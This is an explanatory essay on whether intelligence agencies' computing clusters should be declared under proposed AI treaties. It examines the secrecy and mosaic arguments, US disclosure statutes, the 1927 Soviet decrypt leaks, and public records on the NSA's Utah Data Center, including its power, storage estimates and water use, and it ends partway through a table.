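# Signals-Intelligence Secrecy and the Declaration of Intelligence Agencies' Computing Clusters

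## What signals-intelligence agencies compute and why they resist declaring it

Signals intelligence is intelligence obtained by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The agencies responsible for it are the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in Britain. Both run large computing installations and have long treated the scale of these installations as secret.

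The secrecy of signals-intelligence agencies conflicts with proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). An agreement that limits AI development has to establish where the large computers are, so under these proposals each state would give its treaty partners a declaration, a formal report of the facilities or equipment it holds. The declarations would cover clusters, which are sets of computer chips networked closely enough to work on one task. An intelligence agency's clusters would have to be declared too, unless the agreement contained a national-security exemption, a clause that excludes security-related activities or sites from a rule. The case for such an exemption rests on the secrecy argument, the claim that declaring an agency's computing would cause harm by revealing what the agency can collect or decrypt.

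### What the computers do

Much of the work is sorting. The NSA can't monitor every radio circuit, so, according to an agency affidavit in *Salisbury v. United States*, it picks the channels likely to yield the highest proportion of foreign intelligence and collects everything on them. In the 1970s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), computers then scanned the intercepts against "watchlists" of words and phrases and printed the likely messages for analysts. The agency discarded the rest unread. Cheaper storage has since made it practical to keep much more and search it later, so a modern agency needs disks as well as processors.

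Cryptanalysis, recovering the content of encrypted messages without being given the key, uses computers differently. The crudest method is to try every key. A key of *n* binary digits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra digit doubles the work. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ keys a second would run through all the 56-bit keys of the Data Encryption Standard, the US government's cipher of the 1970s, in under a tenth of a second. It would need about eleven trillion years for the 128-bit keys that are common today, and a machine twice the size would still need more than five trillion. Codebreakers therefore look for shortcuts, such as a mathematical weakness, a badly generated or stolen key, or an operator's carelessness. Some shortcuts still take enormous computing power to exploit, and for those the size of the cluster matters a good deal.

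More recently, agencies have begun to run AI models that can transcribe recorded speech, translate it, and pick out or summarize the items worth an analyst's time. They publish little about how much of this they do on their own hardware. Running AI models is the use of computing that bears most directly on an AI agreement, because chips that run a translation model can also train a new model, and an outsider looking at the building can't tell which they are doing.

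### Declaring a cluster and inspecting one

Declared clusters go on a register with whatever details the agreement requires. Location and owner are obvious candidates. Size could be listed in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip, or as technical load, the electric power available to a data center's computers, excluding cooling and lighting. Technical load reveals less, because it limits how many chips a hall can run but doesn't show what kind of machines are there. An H100 and its share of the server draw somewhat over a kilowatt, so a hall with ten megawatts of technical load can run fewer than ten thousand of them. But the same ten megawatts could instead power storage racks, or special-purpose codebreaking chips that are useless for AI.

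An inspection sends people or instruments to check what was declared. This is a greater risk to secrecy, because a declaration need reveal only what negotiators agreed in advance, whereas an inspector walking through the hall sees whatever is there, including the make of the machines, the cabling, the labels on the racks and the staff. Treaties deal with that risk through managed access, which lets the host hide what is irrelevant to the treaty while still answering the inspectors' question. An agency could reasonably accept an entry on a register and refuse a visit, so an objection to inspectors is not necessarily an objection to declaring, though people who argue for exemptions often conflate the two.

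### The secrecy argument as a chain

Spelled out, the secrecy argument has five steps.

1. The declaration reveals the size, type or place of a cluster.
2. From that, an adversary infers what the agency is capable of.
3. The inference tells the adversary something it did not already know.
4. The adversary acts on it: it changes its ciphers, moves its traffic to other channels, or attacks the site.
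5. The harm that follows outweighs what the agreement gains by having the cluster on the register.

The argument depends on all five conditions. Declaring a revealing fact may do no damage if adversaries can already learn it from satellite photographs. An adversary may also learn something new but have no useful response, if it already encrypts everything as well as it knows how.

An agency's judgment carries the least authority when it weighs the harm of declaring a cluster against the gain. The agency knows about the harm, but the gain depends on what other states would do with the same exemption. A clause that exempts an American codebreaking cluster also exempts whatever a rival government chooses to call one, and treaty partners would then have no way to tell an exempt cluster from a hidden AI project.

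Readers can test these steps against public cases, including the Utah Data Center, an NSA site about which the US government itself published a good deal, and a draft AI agreement that would put intelligence clusters on a register.

### Four things a declaration might give away

"Capability" covers several secrets, and a declaration threatens them unequally.

The gravest secret is which ciphers the agency can break, because an adversary who learns that can switch to another cipher and shut the agency out. Yet the size of a computer is weak evidence of which ciphers it can break, as both the key-search arithmetic and the history of codebreaking suggest. John Tiltman was a British army officer who became one of his country's leading codebreakers. In *Experiences 1920-1939*, a memoir the NSA has since declassified, he recalls that in 1921 he traced the keys of one Soviet diplomatic cipher to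 an out-of-print pocket edition of George Wither, an obscure seventeenth-century poet, which he found in the British Museum Library. A few years later Moscow ordered its cipher clerks in Kabul to sign every message in cipher, and each signature gave the British some forty digits of key. *British SIGINT and the Bear, 1919-1941* (McKay, 1997) calls the volume of intercepted traffic another major determinant of success, and notes that the British solved whole Soviet cipher tables only after they obtained large quantities of telegrams from the post office in Peking. Codebreakers in those years worked with pencil and paper, and machines have done far more of the work since. But a machine still needs a weakness in the cipher to attack, and a register of computing clusters would not list those weaknesses.

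How much data the agency keeps is a separate matter. An adversary who knew that an agency stored everything on a given route for years would behave differently from one who thought the traffic went unrecorded. Scale is closer to being the secret itself here, because storage capacity limits how much the agency can keep. But a register that counts processing chips reveals little about storage, and one that records total technical load includes storage without showing its share.

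States would also have to update their register entries, and a series of entries can show an agency suddenly expanding. For example, McKay gives staff figures for the Government Code and Cypher School, the British codebreaking office from which GCHQ descends. The school had 53 people in 1919, 125 in 1939, 3,293 by December 1942 and almost 9,000 by January 1945. A German analyst with those numbers would have had good reason to ask what so many people were finding to read, though he might also have attributed the growth to the war. Such a trend would not reveal which cipher had failed, but the suspicion it raised could be enough to prompt a review of them all.

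Last, a declaration may help an enemy target the site. Any military site faces this risk, which is unrelated to codebreaking. The enemy would need precise coordinates, knowledge that a particular building belongs to the agency, and perhaps details of its power supply. An agreement could withhold some of this information, for instance by recording a region instead of an address, and still include the number of chips. The address of a very large building with its own substation may not be much of a secret anyway.

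### The legal basis in the United States

American law protects the NSA from disclosure more broadly than it protects most agencies. Section 6 of the *National Security Agency Act of 1959*, now 50 U.S.C. 3605 in the U.S. Code (2019), provides that nothing in that act "or any other law" shall be construed to require disclosure of the agency's organization, functions or activities, or the names, titles, salaries or number of its employees. The section matters most in disputes under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records but exempts those that another statute protects. By including the number of employees, Congress treated even a simple measure of the agency's size as worth protecting, and a count of chips is a similar measure.

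Section 6 stops courts and requesters from forcing the NSA to disclose the information, but it does not forbid the government to release it. A president could therefore declare an NSA cluster to treaty partners without violating the section. The agency's lawyers might argue that the section's phrase "any other law" includes treaty obligations, so that no agreement could compel a declaration. Congress could settle that point with an implementing statute that names section 6.

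Section 798 of title 18, in the 2011 edition of the U.S. Code, also makes it a crime to knowingly disclose certain kinds of classified information to an unauthorized person, punishable by a fine, up to ten years in prison, or both. The protected kinds include information about codes and ciphers, communication intelligence activities, and messages obtained through those activities. They also include the design, construction, use, maintenance or repair of any device that a government uses, or plans to use, for cryptographic or communication intelligence purposes. A cluster that searches intercepts seems to be such a device, particularly as the Code defines communication intelligence to include all procedures and methods for intercepting communications and getting information from them. So an engineer who leaked the number of chips in a codebreaking hall would be taking a serious risk. But the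 offense applies only if the information is classified at the time and the recipient is unauthorized, so section 798 would not prohibit the government from declaring the number if it first declassified it or cleared treaty partners to receive it.

Both statutes let the executive branch decide whether to disclose the size of an NSA cluster. Outsiders therefore can't force disclosure, but neither statute provides a reason for the government to refuse it.

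### The mosaic argument

When agencies explain why they withhold a fact that looks unimportant, they often use the mosaic argument, which holds that individually harmless facts become revealing when combined. *Halkin v. Helms* is an early case in which a court strongly accepted this argument. Twenty-seven people and organizations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued over the NSA programs MINARET, which monitored foreign signals from 1967 to 1973, and SHAMROCK, which processed all telegrams entering or leaving the United States. The plaintiffs wanted to know whether the NSA had acquired their international messages. The Secretary of Defense invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security.

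The plaintiffs replied that the bare fact of interception would reveal neither which circuits the NSA watched nor how. The D.C. Circuit called this "naive". A person whose messages the agency had intercepted would know which circuits he had used. A foreign government that had corresponded with several of the plaintiffs could work out which circuits the NSA monitored by comparing the plaintiffs whose messages it had acquired with those whose messages it had missed. Foreign intelligence, the judges wrote, resembled "the construction of a mosaic" more than a cloak-and-dagger affair. They held that courts owe such secrecy claims the "utmost deference" and need only find a reasonable danger of harmful exposure. The trial judge had ordered the government to answer on SHAMROCK because so much about that program was already public, but the appeals court reversed that order.

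This reasoning is persuasive about targets because the court named the pieces of information and showed how they fit together. Anyone making the same argument about a cluster would have to specify which other facts an adversary has, and what it could infer from them after learning that a hall contained, say, twenty thousand chips. *Halkin* does not address this. The same opinion, drawing on Senate hearings from 1975, publicly described how NSA computers selected messages for reading, so disclosing some facts about the agency's computing was evidently tolerable.

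The standard scholarly criticism of the mosaic theory is Pozen (2005), *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*. Pozen accepts the theory as "essentially valid" but objects that agencies pressed it more aggressively after the attacks of September 2001, in forms that nobody could falsify and that invited overreach. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely. If an agency need not say which pieces of information combine to reveal what, it can use the theory to withhold any fact, however trivial. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, finds the theory uncontroversial as a description of how intelligence analysts work, but notes that litigants usually offer it as an argument for some conclusion, which the description alone does not support.

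A fair test of a declaration would compare what an adversary can infer with and without the declared figure. The mosaic argument can support either side. An adversary that already has a lot of other information may need only one more number, or it may know so much that the number adds nothing. Which is true depends on the facts of each site.

### The 1927 decrypts

The best historical evidence for the agencies' position comes from London. On 12 May 1927 British police raided Arcos, a Soviet trading company, and the Soviet trade delegation, looking for a missing confidential document that they did not find. On 24 May the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, defended his government's proposed break with Moscow in the House of Commons. According to Hansard (1927), the official record of Parliament, he read Soviet diplomatic telegrams to the House. One was an instruction from Moscow to its representative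 in Peking about Mikhail Borodin, a Soviet agent in China. Another was from the Soviet chargé d'affaires in London to Moscow. While reading it, Baldwin remarked that "there is one word missing", as there might well be in an intercepted text.

Two days later the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the Commons that producing more of this material was unnecessary and therefore undesirable, but Hansard records that he quoted another Soviet message in the same speech. The government also printed some of the telegrams. When asked about one of them, Chamberlain gave its signature, its reference number (6248/538) and a paragraph missing from the printed version, according to Hansard's *Russian Documents (Command Paper 2874)*. Anyone in Moscow with the original file could now find the exact message and see which cipher had been used to send it.

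Moscow stood to gain by acting because its ciphers at the time had a weakness that one-time pads remove. A Soviet clerk turned his text into groups of digits from a code book, then added digits, without carrying, from a long table called the additive. Tiltman describes tables of a thousand five-digit groups, and an operator could start at any point in the table. Because many messages drew on one table, two sometimes used the same stretch of it. If the coded messages are P₁ and P₂ and the shared stretch is K, the intercepted texts are P₁ + K and P₂ + K. Subtracting one from the other removes K and leaves P₁ − P₂, which a patient analyst can separate into the two coded messages. A one-time pad prevents this overlap by giving each message its own random digits and never reusing them. Used properly, it cannot be broken with any amount of computing.

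McKay writes that after the 1927 revelation the Russians "at last" switched to one-time pads, and that their diplomatic traffic then resisted cryptanalysis for some time. Tiltman, who was working on Moscow's links with Kabul and Tashkent from a station in India, dates the first pads to 1928 and says his section was recovering additives and code books until that summer. The loss was severe, since after the change the section could read hardly anything beyond one or two stereotyped messages, even though operators were allowed to use each pad twice. Tiltman does not connect the pads with Baldwin's speech, and Soviet ciphers had changed repeatedly through the 1920s, so the causal link is plausible but rests on timing and McKay's judgment.

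Two further facts in McKay's account weaken the moral. Britain had spectacularly leaked its success against Soviet ciphers before, and Moscow had taken countermeasures, yet the traffic had stayed readable. One-time pads are awkward for a large network, which may be why Moscow switched to them only after another exposure. And from 1930 Tiltman was reading the traffic of the Comintern, the Moscow-run organization of Communist parties, so the Soviet response did not cover everything Moscow controlled.

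A second case from the same years also supports the agencies. The NSA's declassified paper *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960) concerns Room 40, the British Admiralty's codebreaking office in the First World War. In 1925 an American lawyer in London gained access to a file of more than 10,000 of its decrypts. He took several hundred out of Britain and gave them to the German government in 1927 in the course of a lawsuit. Within weeks, according to the paper, the German army and foreign office began urgent programs to improve their ciphers. The paper credits these programs directly with the plugboard Enigma machine, the version Britain had to break in the next war, and with a large increase in German one-time pads.

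In both cases the adversary received its own messages, or messages about its own affairs, in plain text, which revealed that its ciphers had been broken and which ones needed replacing. Neither case involved the size of a facility. The Government Code and Cypher School had 94 staff in 1924. From that figure, Moscow could have learned that Britain had a small codebreaking office, but not whether anyone there could read the telegrams to Peking.

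## The Utah Data Center: what the government published about a secret facility

The Utah Data Center is a computing site that the NSA runs for the wider US intelligence community at Camp Williams, a National Guard training base about 26 miles south of Salt Lake City. The NSA keeps its contents secret. Its location, planned electrical capacity, floor area and price were all public before builders broke ground in January 2011, because the agency needed money from Congress and the Army needed a contractor. A declaration would contain roughly these facts, so the site shows what outsiders can and can't infer from them.

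### The paper trail

The first detailed description dates from 13 May 2009, when the NSA asked Congress for fiscal 2010 construction money. The unclassified *NSA Military Construction, Utah Datacenter FY 2010 Budget Estimates* described a data center with 30 megawatts of technical load and enough installed infrastructure to support 65 megawatts later. It specified a power density suited to current high-performance machines and Tier 3 reliability, an industry grade meaning operators can service any part of the power or cooling system without switching off the computers. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics reported the same power figures at the time, along with a 120-acre site and a request for $800 million, half the planned cost of two phases.

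All of this information was available without a leak. *Construction Programs (C-1)* (2009) is one of the construction lists that the Department of Defense sends to Congress every year and posts online.

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which managed the construction, published the floor area. In the autumn of 2009 it held an "industry day" for prospective contractors. According to Data Center Knowledge, the Corps's website for the event listed 100,000 square feet of raised floor for computers and 900,000 square feet of technical support and administrative space. The Corps repeated the 30-megawatt figure and said a later phase might add 35 more. It also told bidders they would be building a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, the government's term for a space secure enough for its most closely held intelligence.

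In a release of 28 May 2010, the NSA's press office then confirmed Camp Williams as the location of an intelligence community data center and announced a contract with a Utah state corporation to supply its power, water and sewers (NSA, 2010). That September the Army awarded the main construction contract, worth $1.2 billion according to Dark Reading (2010). HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists the contract's maximum value as $1,251,343,793. When work began, the NSA put the price in the headline of its announcement, *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011), and called the project the largest that the Department of Defense then had under way in the country.

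### Fort Gordon and Fort Meade

The NSA had described other sites in the same way. Its *Military Construction, Defense-Wide FY 2009 Budget Estimates* (2008) covers two of them, Fort Gordon in Georgia and the agency's headquarters at Fort Meade in Maryland.

At Fort Gordon the agency was building an operations center for about $341 million. It published the secure floor area (470,799 square feet), the standby generator capacity (20,000 kilowatts) and the air conditioning capacity (an estimated 4,000 tons). It also listed $88.9 million of command, communications and computer equipment that it would buy for the building with money from other accounts. But it entered "classified" for the number of personnel, and under mission it wrote only that its activities were classified.

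The NSA published no technical load for Fort Gordon, but a reader can estimate a limit from the building's cooling capacity. A ton of air conditioning removes about 3.5 kilowatts of heat, so 4,000 tons remove about 14 megawatts. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the computers, lights and people in the building together could not have produced much more than 14 megawatts of heat for long. This is a small example of the mosaic argument as agencies describe it, since a dull-looking cooling figure lets a reader put a number on electricity use that the agency left out, though only as an upper limit.

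The Fort Meade request was for $31 million to clear the ground for a new utility plant. To justify it, the NSA told Congress that its existing substations were well beyond their useful life, that the power system suffered "unacceptable outages", and that the generators could not provide fully reliable backup. These details would be more useful to a saboteur than a count of chips.

### From a yottabyte to three exabytes

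In 2013 an NSA spokeswoman said that the Utah center's data capacity was classified, but the agency gave its power requirement as 65 megawatts. Both statements appear in an NPR report, *Amid Data Controversy, NSA Builds Its Biggest Data Farm*, carried by the radio station WYSU. Outsiders' estimates of the storage capacity differed enormously.

An exabyte is a billion gigabytes, a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes, and a yottabyte is a thousand zettabytes. Reason's *NSA May Be Spending a Mint on a Data Storage Facility* recounts that *Wired* had written of yottabytes. William Binney, a former NSA technical director turned whistleblower, told NPR that the center would handle five zettabytes, enough by his reckoning for about 100 years of the world's calls and emails. NPR called this an estimate and did not explain how he had reached it. National Geographic (2013) then repeated the figure, credited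 it to NPR and called it a "simple fact".

In July 2013 *Forbes* published blueprints showing an emergency exit plan and three levels of one data hall. The magazine did not say how it had obtained them, according to TheBlaze's *Blueprints of the NSA's Secretive Utah Data Center Revealed* (2013). *Forbes* consulted Brewster Kahle, the engineer behind the Internet Archive, which stores copies of the public web. Kahle allowed 10 square feet for each server rack and estimated 10,000 racks, according to Silicon Valley Watcher's *Blueprints Reveal NSA's Utah Mega Storage Center Is Not Quite So Mega*. At 1.2 petabytes (thousandths of an exabyte) per rack, the total would be 12 exabytes. A second expert assumed 13-square-foot racks, space between them and less storage in each, and estimated less than 3 exabytes, according to the *Forbes* extract posted by Recursion (2013) in *Blueprints Of NSA's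 Data Center In Utah Suggest It Holds Less Info*. The larger racks alone would have reduced Kahle's total only to about 9 exabytes, so the aisles and the lower storage per rack account for the rest of the difference.

The storage estimates can also be checked against electric power. *Capacity of the Utah Data Center* (2013), a post on the signals-intelligence blog Lux Ex Umbra, started from a projection by Chris Gladwin of the storage company Cleversafe that 10 exabytes on 10-terabyte drives would need 11 megawatts. With the 4-terabyte drives of 2013, the same amount of storage would need two and a half times as many drives and so about 27.5 megawatts, or 2.75 megawatts per exabyte. The table applies that rate to each estimate. It also includes a figure of 5 exabytes for 100,000 square feet, based on The Salt Lake Tribune's rough calculation that commercial drives could fit up to 50 petabytes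 into about 1,000 square feet.

| Estimate | Origin | Exabytes | Power needed with 4-terabyte drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yottabyte | *Wired*, as reported by Reason | 1,000,000 | 2,750,000 MW |
| 5 zettabytes | Binney, in the NPR report | 5,000 | 13,750 MW |
| 12 exabytes | Kahle, from the blueprints | 12 | 33 MW |
| 5 exabytes | Drive density in The Salt Lake Tribune | 5 | 14 MW |
| Under 3 exabytes | Second *Forbes* expert | 3 | 8 MW |

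Storing a yottabyte on those drives would have required more than twice the generating capacity of the United States, and storing Binney's five zettabytes would have required more than 200 times the site's planned maximum power. The estimates probably differ so much because they were made in different ways. The large ones look like guesses about how much communication the world produces and the NSA might want, whereas Kahle and the second expert calculated how much would fit in the room. Tape could ease the power limit, since a tape on a shelf uses no electricity, but it still takes up floor space. The estimates also become outdated quickly as drives improve. Drives of around 30 terabytes are now on sale, so a hall refitted with them could hold about seven times as much as it did with 4-terabyte ones.

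Kahle hardly needed the blueprints for this estimate. The Corps had put the floor area, 100,000 square feet, on its website in 2009, and dividing that by 10 square feet per rack gives 10,000 racks. A foreign intelligence service could have done the same calculation four years before *Forbes* did.

It is less clear whether the answer would have helped that service. *NSA Utah Data Center Blueprints Reveal It Holds Less Than Thought*, cold fjord's summary of the *Forbes* article, puts a year of all US phone calls at about 272 petabytes. So 12 exabytes would hold 44 years of those calls, and 3 exabytes would hold 11. A foreign government worried about its own calls would conclude from either figure that the NSA had room to keep them, if it was collecting them. The uncertainty matters more for video, because video takes far more space and an agency has to choose what to keep.

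Some American experts tried to infer the agency's intentions from the amount of storage. Allan Friedman of the Brookings Institution told The Salt Lake Tribune that it was far more than anyone would need to hold the contents of every hard drive owned by every American. If Kahle was right, the center had room for less than 40 gigabytes per American, a small part of an ordinary drive at the time. Friedman was working from bad numbers, and a competent adversary might have done better, but his mistake shows how easily such inferences go wrong when the amount of storage is a guess. An agency might even prefer its adversaries to believe the yottabyte figure.

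### Fifty thousand chips, or none

An AI agreement would be concerned with processors more than disks. An Nvidia H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.3 kilowatts. Dividing the site's planned maximum by that figure gives

65,000 kW ÷ 1.3 kW ≈ 50,000 H100s.

The first phase, at 30 megawatts, could have powered about 23,000 H100s. The site had enough floor space for 50,000. H100s usually come eight to a server, so 50,000 of them need 6,250 servers. Even with only one server per rack, and using the second *Forbes* expert's figure of 13 square feet per rack, they would occupy about 81,000 of the 100,000 square feet. Power is the tighter limit, so the site as published could run at most 50,000 H100s at full load. A cluster that size could train a large AI model.

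The building could also hold none, if the NSA has filled it with disks or codebreaking chips. The 65-megawatt figure doesn't show how busy the machines are or what data they hold.

The ceiling also rises as chips become more efficient. If a later chip does twice as much work per watt as an H100, the same 65 megawatts can support 100,000 H100-equivalents. Treaty partners who wanted to use technical load as a limit on computing would have to revise the conversion every time a more efficient chip came out.

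A register entry for Utah that gave only the location and the planned technical load would have repeated what the NSA told Congress in 2009. The secrecy argument against such an entry fails at its third step, because the adversary would learn nothing new. An entry in H100-equivalents, however, would show whether the site was a storage depot or an AI cluster, which the construction papers do not. If the NSA has a good objection to declaring the Utah site, it concerns the number of chips.

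### The site in 2026

*Data Center Growth in Utah and the United States* (2026) gives the best current figure for the site's power, listing the NSA's center among Utah's operating data centers at 54 megawatts. The University of Utah's Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute produced the summary, which later went before a committee of the state legislature. The figure is plausible, since it falls between the 30 megawatts of the first phase and the eventual 65, but the NSA did not supply it. The institute compiled its list from commercial directories, permits, company websites and news reports, and its power column mixes computer load with total rated capacity.

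The commercial directories give conflicting figures for the site's power. Baxtel, one of those the institute used, lists four data halls with up to 18.75 megawatts each, or 75 megawatts in total, but the same page gives the site's constant use as 65 megawatts. Cleanview's *NSA Utah Data Center* lists 3 megawatts for a building of 39,926 square feet, and Cleanview's page for another building on the site lists 5 megawatts for 66,475 square feet. Both work out to 75 watts per square foot, which suggests that somebody multiplied floor area by a standard allowance. The NSA's own plan for the first phase implied 300 watts per square foot of computer floor.

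The site may be growing. ConstructConnect, a listing service for building contracts, has a tender for a "Consolidated Missions Facility" for NSA Utah at Camp Williams. It gives a street address and a target price starting at $375 million. The name could refer to offices as well as computers, so the tender is weak evidence of additional computing. Grist reports that the existing center consumed more than 126 million gallons of water in the year to September 2025, so that center is in use.

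An agency lawyer could use this confusion to argue against declaring the site. The firmest public numbers are still those in the 2009 construction plans, so a foreign intelligence service that relies on open sources has to guess what has happened since. A declaration that the United States kept up to date would give that service a current figure. Although the site's designed size is public, the amount of power the NSA uses there today may be secret. An agreement could preserve part of that uncertainty by recording the maximum load a site can support and leaving out its actual consumption.

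### Publishing the address

The NSA could hardly have hidden the Utah site. Officials expected the project to need between 5,000 and 10,000 construction workers, according to Hoover (2009). Contractors had to know the location, and the state had to run pipes and power lines to it. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah's massive data centers can't get the power they need* (2026) includes a photograph of the facility taken that February. Any government with satellite imagery can find a million square feet of building with its own substation. Publishing the location let the NSA take open bids and get local help, and concealing it would have kept the site secret for a few months at most.

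The NSA withholds the locations of some construction projects. NSA's *FY 2010 Military Construction Project Data* (2009), from the same budget year as the Utah request, lists another project's installation and location as "Classified." A year later, in a request for overseas operations, NSA's *FY 2011 Military Construction Project Data* (2010) omitted a project's location and title but gave its cost, $41.9 million. The agency evidently decides site by site what to disclose. It was still naming its large domestic projects last year. NSA's *FY 2026 Military Construction Program* (2025) includes $500 million for a cryptologic center in San Antonio and $455 million for a building at Fort Meade.

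Overseas listening posts warrant different treatment because they have to be near what they listen to. A post's address can therefore reveal which signals it receives and which foreign government agreed to host it. A data center receives its data over a network, so its address reveals little about its sources. Harvey Davis, the NSA's director for installations and logistics, told NPR that analysts "don't particularly care from whence the data came". He said Utah topped the list because electricity there was available and fairly cheap.

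The remaining danger is an attack on the building. Unlike the loss of a source, an attack is visible, and the agency can prepare for it with ordinary measures. *NSA Building Massive Data Center in Utah* (Schneier, 2009) records that the first construction money for Utah included $9.3 million for a vehicle inspection facility and $6.8 million for perimeter fencing. Dispersal is another defense. *NSA To Build 20-Acre Data Center In Utah* (Pickens) reports that the NSA began looking to spread its operations beyond Fort Meade after the attacks of September 2001, and hurried the search when the local electricity grid ran out of capacity. But an adversary that learns the NSA is reading its cipher can change the cipher quietly. Physical defenses don't prevent that, and the NSA may not find out why it can no longer read the messages.

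The risk of attack is still real. The route of a power feed, the position of the generators or the floor plan in *Forbes* would help an attacker, but an AI agreement would not require any of them to be declared. The Fort Meade request shows that the NSA has at times disclosed more of these details than a register would require.

The agency's case for keeping locations secret is stronger for two kinds of cluster than it is for Utah. One is a small cluster in an ordinary commercial building, which satellites can't pick out and which is safe mainly because nobody knows whose it is. Recording its region instead of its address would keep most of that protection. The other is a cluster that the public budget doesn't mention. Construction papers reveal some sites but leave an adversary unsure how many more there are. A register has to be complete to be useful, so a government that had successfully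 hidden a site would have to reveal that it exists.

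## The 2014 dispute over the Utah Data Center's water records

The Utah Data Center buys its cooling water from Bluffdale, a small city next to Camp Williams. The NSA had published the center's planned power before construction began, but in 2013 and 2014 it tried to stop the city from releasing the center's water figures. One of its officials explained in writing how an outsider could use them to learn about the agency's intelligence work, so each step of the secrecy argument can be tested.

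### The request and the ruling

In May 2013 Nate Carlisle, a reporter for The Salt Lake Tribune, asked for local records about the data center. The files he received a few months later had the water figures blacked out, according to TheBlaze's *Why the NSA Tried to Keep Its Water Use a Secret* (2014). He asked again in December under Utah's public records law, and Bluffdale denied the request. The Salt Lake Tribune (2014) reported that the city cited a state provision against releasing records that would jeopardize the security of government property or programs, and also said that the NSA did not want the records released.

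Carlisle asked because Utah is the second-driest state and the Tribune had found that Bluffdale was selling the NSA water at a discount. The agency paid $2.05 per thousand gallons, while large customers usually paid $3.25, according to Gizmodo's *The NSA Has Been Ordered To Disclose How Much Water It Uses*.

David Sherman, the NSA's associate director for policy and records, gave the agency's reasons in an undated letter to the city. He wrote that the rate of water use would ultimately let someone determine the center's computing power and capabilities, and that "one could then deduce how much intelligence NSA is collecting and maintaining". When Bluffdale's city attorney, Vaughn Pickell, argued the case on behalf of military lawyers, he explained a step the letter had left out. He said that someone could work out the center's electricity use from its water use, and then its computing power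 from its electricity use. He also said that releasing the figures would violate federal law.

The State Records Committee, a seven-member panel that heard appeals under the records law, rejected these arguments in March 2014 by a vote of 5–0. Ernest Rowley, who made the motion, said the water belonged to the public. Patricia Smith-Mansfield, the governor's designee, said she thought the release would not jeopardize the NSA, Data Center Dynamics reported. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the law requires officials to favor public access when the competing interests are of equal weight.

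No judge seems to have ruled on Pickell's claim about federal law. Utah State Archives' *State Records Committee Decisions & Orders* lists Carlisle's appeal as granted, with no later court case. Pickell may have had in mind section 6 of the National Security Agency Act, but Carlisle argued that the NSA's wishes were irrelevant because the city had created and held the records. KSL's *Bluffdale to no longer defer to Utah records panel* reports that Bluffdale's council later voted to remove the state committee from the city's appeals process, and that Pickell said the change had nothing to do with the Tribune's request.

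### What the bills contained

The Tribune published monthly figures for January 2012 through February 2014. Water use peaked at 6.2 million gallons in July 2013, or about 200,000 gallons a day. An Associated Press report carried by KSL gives 3.8 million gallons for December 2013, nearly 4.9 million for January 2014 and about 2.8 million for February.

Those amounts were far below the forecasts. In 2013 KSL's *New Utah NSA center requires 1.7M gallons of water daily to operate* gave the highest forecast, and the Army Corps of Engineers predicted 1 million gallons a day. The NSA's payments hardly depended on its consumption because it paid a contractual minimum, which rose from about $29,000 a month in July 2013 to about $32,000 by January. At $2.05 per thousand gallons, the July payment of $28,596 would have bought about 14 million gallons, more than twice what the center used.

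Outsiders disagreed about what the figures meant. Pete Ashdown, who ran the local internet provider XMission, asked why an unfinished site needed so much water, according to FOX 13's *Bluffdale releases water bill for NSA data center* (2014). His own small data center had used 115,000 gallons in a month. James Bamford, who has written several books on the NSA, questioned why the figures were so low and guessed that the center was not fully running. In *Water tips the use of Power in NSA Utah Data Center*, a post on a data center blog, O'Hara (2014) connected the low figures with rumors that electrical faults had limited the site's power.

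### From water to electricity

Many data centers remove their machines' heat by evaporating water. In the typical system that the Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* describes, a chiller moves heat from the water that cools the computer rooms into a second loop of water, which carries it to a cooling tower. Evaporation in the tower releases the heat into the air.

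Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat. If evaporation alone had to remove the heat from 65 megawatts of equipment, the site's planned maximum, the tower would evaporate

65 MJ per second ÷ 2.4 MJ per kg ≈ 27 kg per second ≈ 0.6 million gallons a day.

Each megawatt therefore needs about 9,500 gallons a day. The forecast of 1.7 million gallons was nearly three times the amount needed for 65 megawatts, so an analyst who worked backward from it would have estimated the site's power at about 180 megawatts.

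Part of the gap is probably water that the operators flush away. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operators have to replace some of the water before the minerals clog the system. If they let the minerals reach *c* times their concentration in the supply, the tower takes in *c*/(*c* − 1) times as much water as it evaporates. The 65-megawatt site would need about 1.2 million gallons a day with *c* = 2 and about 0.8 million with *c* = 4. The planners later cut their forecast to 1.2 million gallons, which fits *c* = 2, but the match could be a coincidence because forecasts also include safety margins.

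Weather matters even more. Mark Monroe, an engineer at the design firm DLB Associates, told Data Center Knowledge that designers size a cooling system for the hottest hour of the hottest day with every machine running. Even a fully loaded site might average only 20 to 30 percent of that peak, because outside air can cool the machines for most of the year in Utah. At that rate, a full site with a peak of 1.7 million gallons a day would average 340,000 to 510,000 gallons. The center used less than that even in July 2013, so Monroe thought it was most likely running below capacity.

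Some of the water may not have cooled computers. FOX 13 reported 3.8 million gallons for January 2012, 21 months before the center's scheduled opening, and 58,000 for that April. Builders might have used the January water on the site or to fill pipes and tanks, but a meter doesn't record the purpose. Consumption in January 2014 was well above that in December and February, though cold weather should have kept it low. Somebody may have been testing equipment that month, or the cooling system may have needed a refill.

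Another year of records, which Bluffdale released in 2022, allows a better test. Standard-Examiner's *Yes, data centers use a lot of water* reports that the NSA used more than 128 million gallons between June 2021 and May 2022. An NSA spokesperson volunteered that 34.5 million gallons of it had returned to the city or the Jordan River. Two other sites give a rough idea of how much water a known amount of computing uses. NLR's *High-Performance Computing Data Center Water Usage Efficiency* estimates that cooling towers at a US national laboratory would use about 2 million gallons a year for nearly 1 megawatt of computing. Meta's campus at Eagle Mountain, Utah, used a little over 35 million gallons of water and more than a million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to Grist. That averages about 114 megawatts. The table applies each method to the NSA's 128 million gallons.

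| Method | Implied average power of the NSA site |
|---|---|
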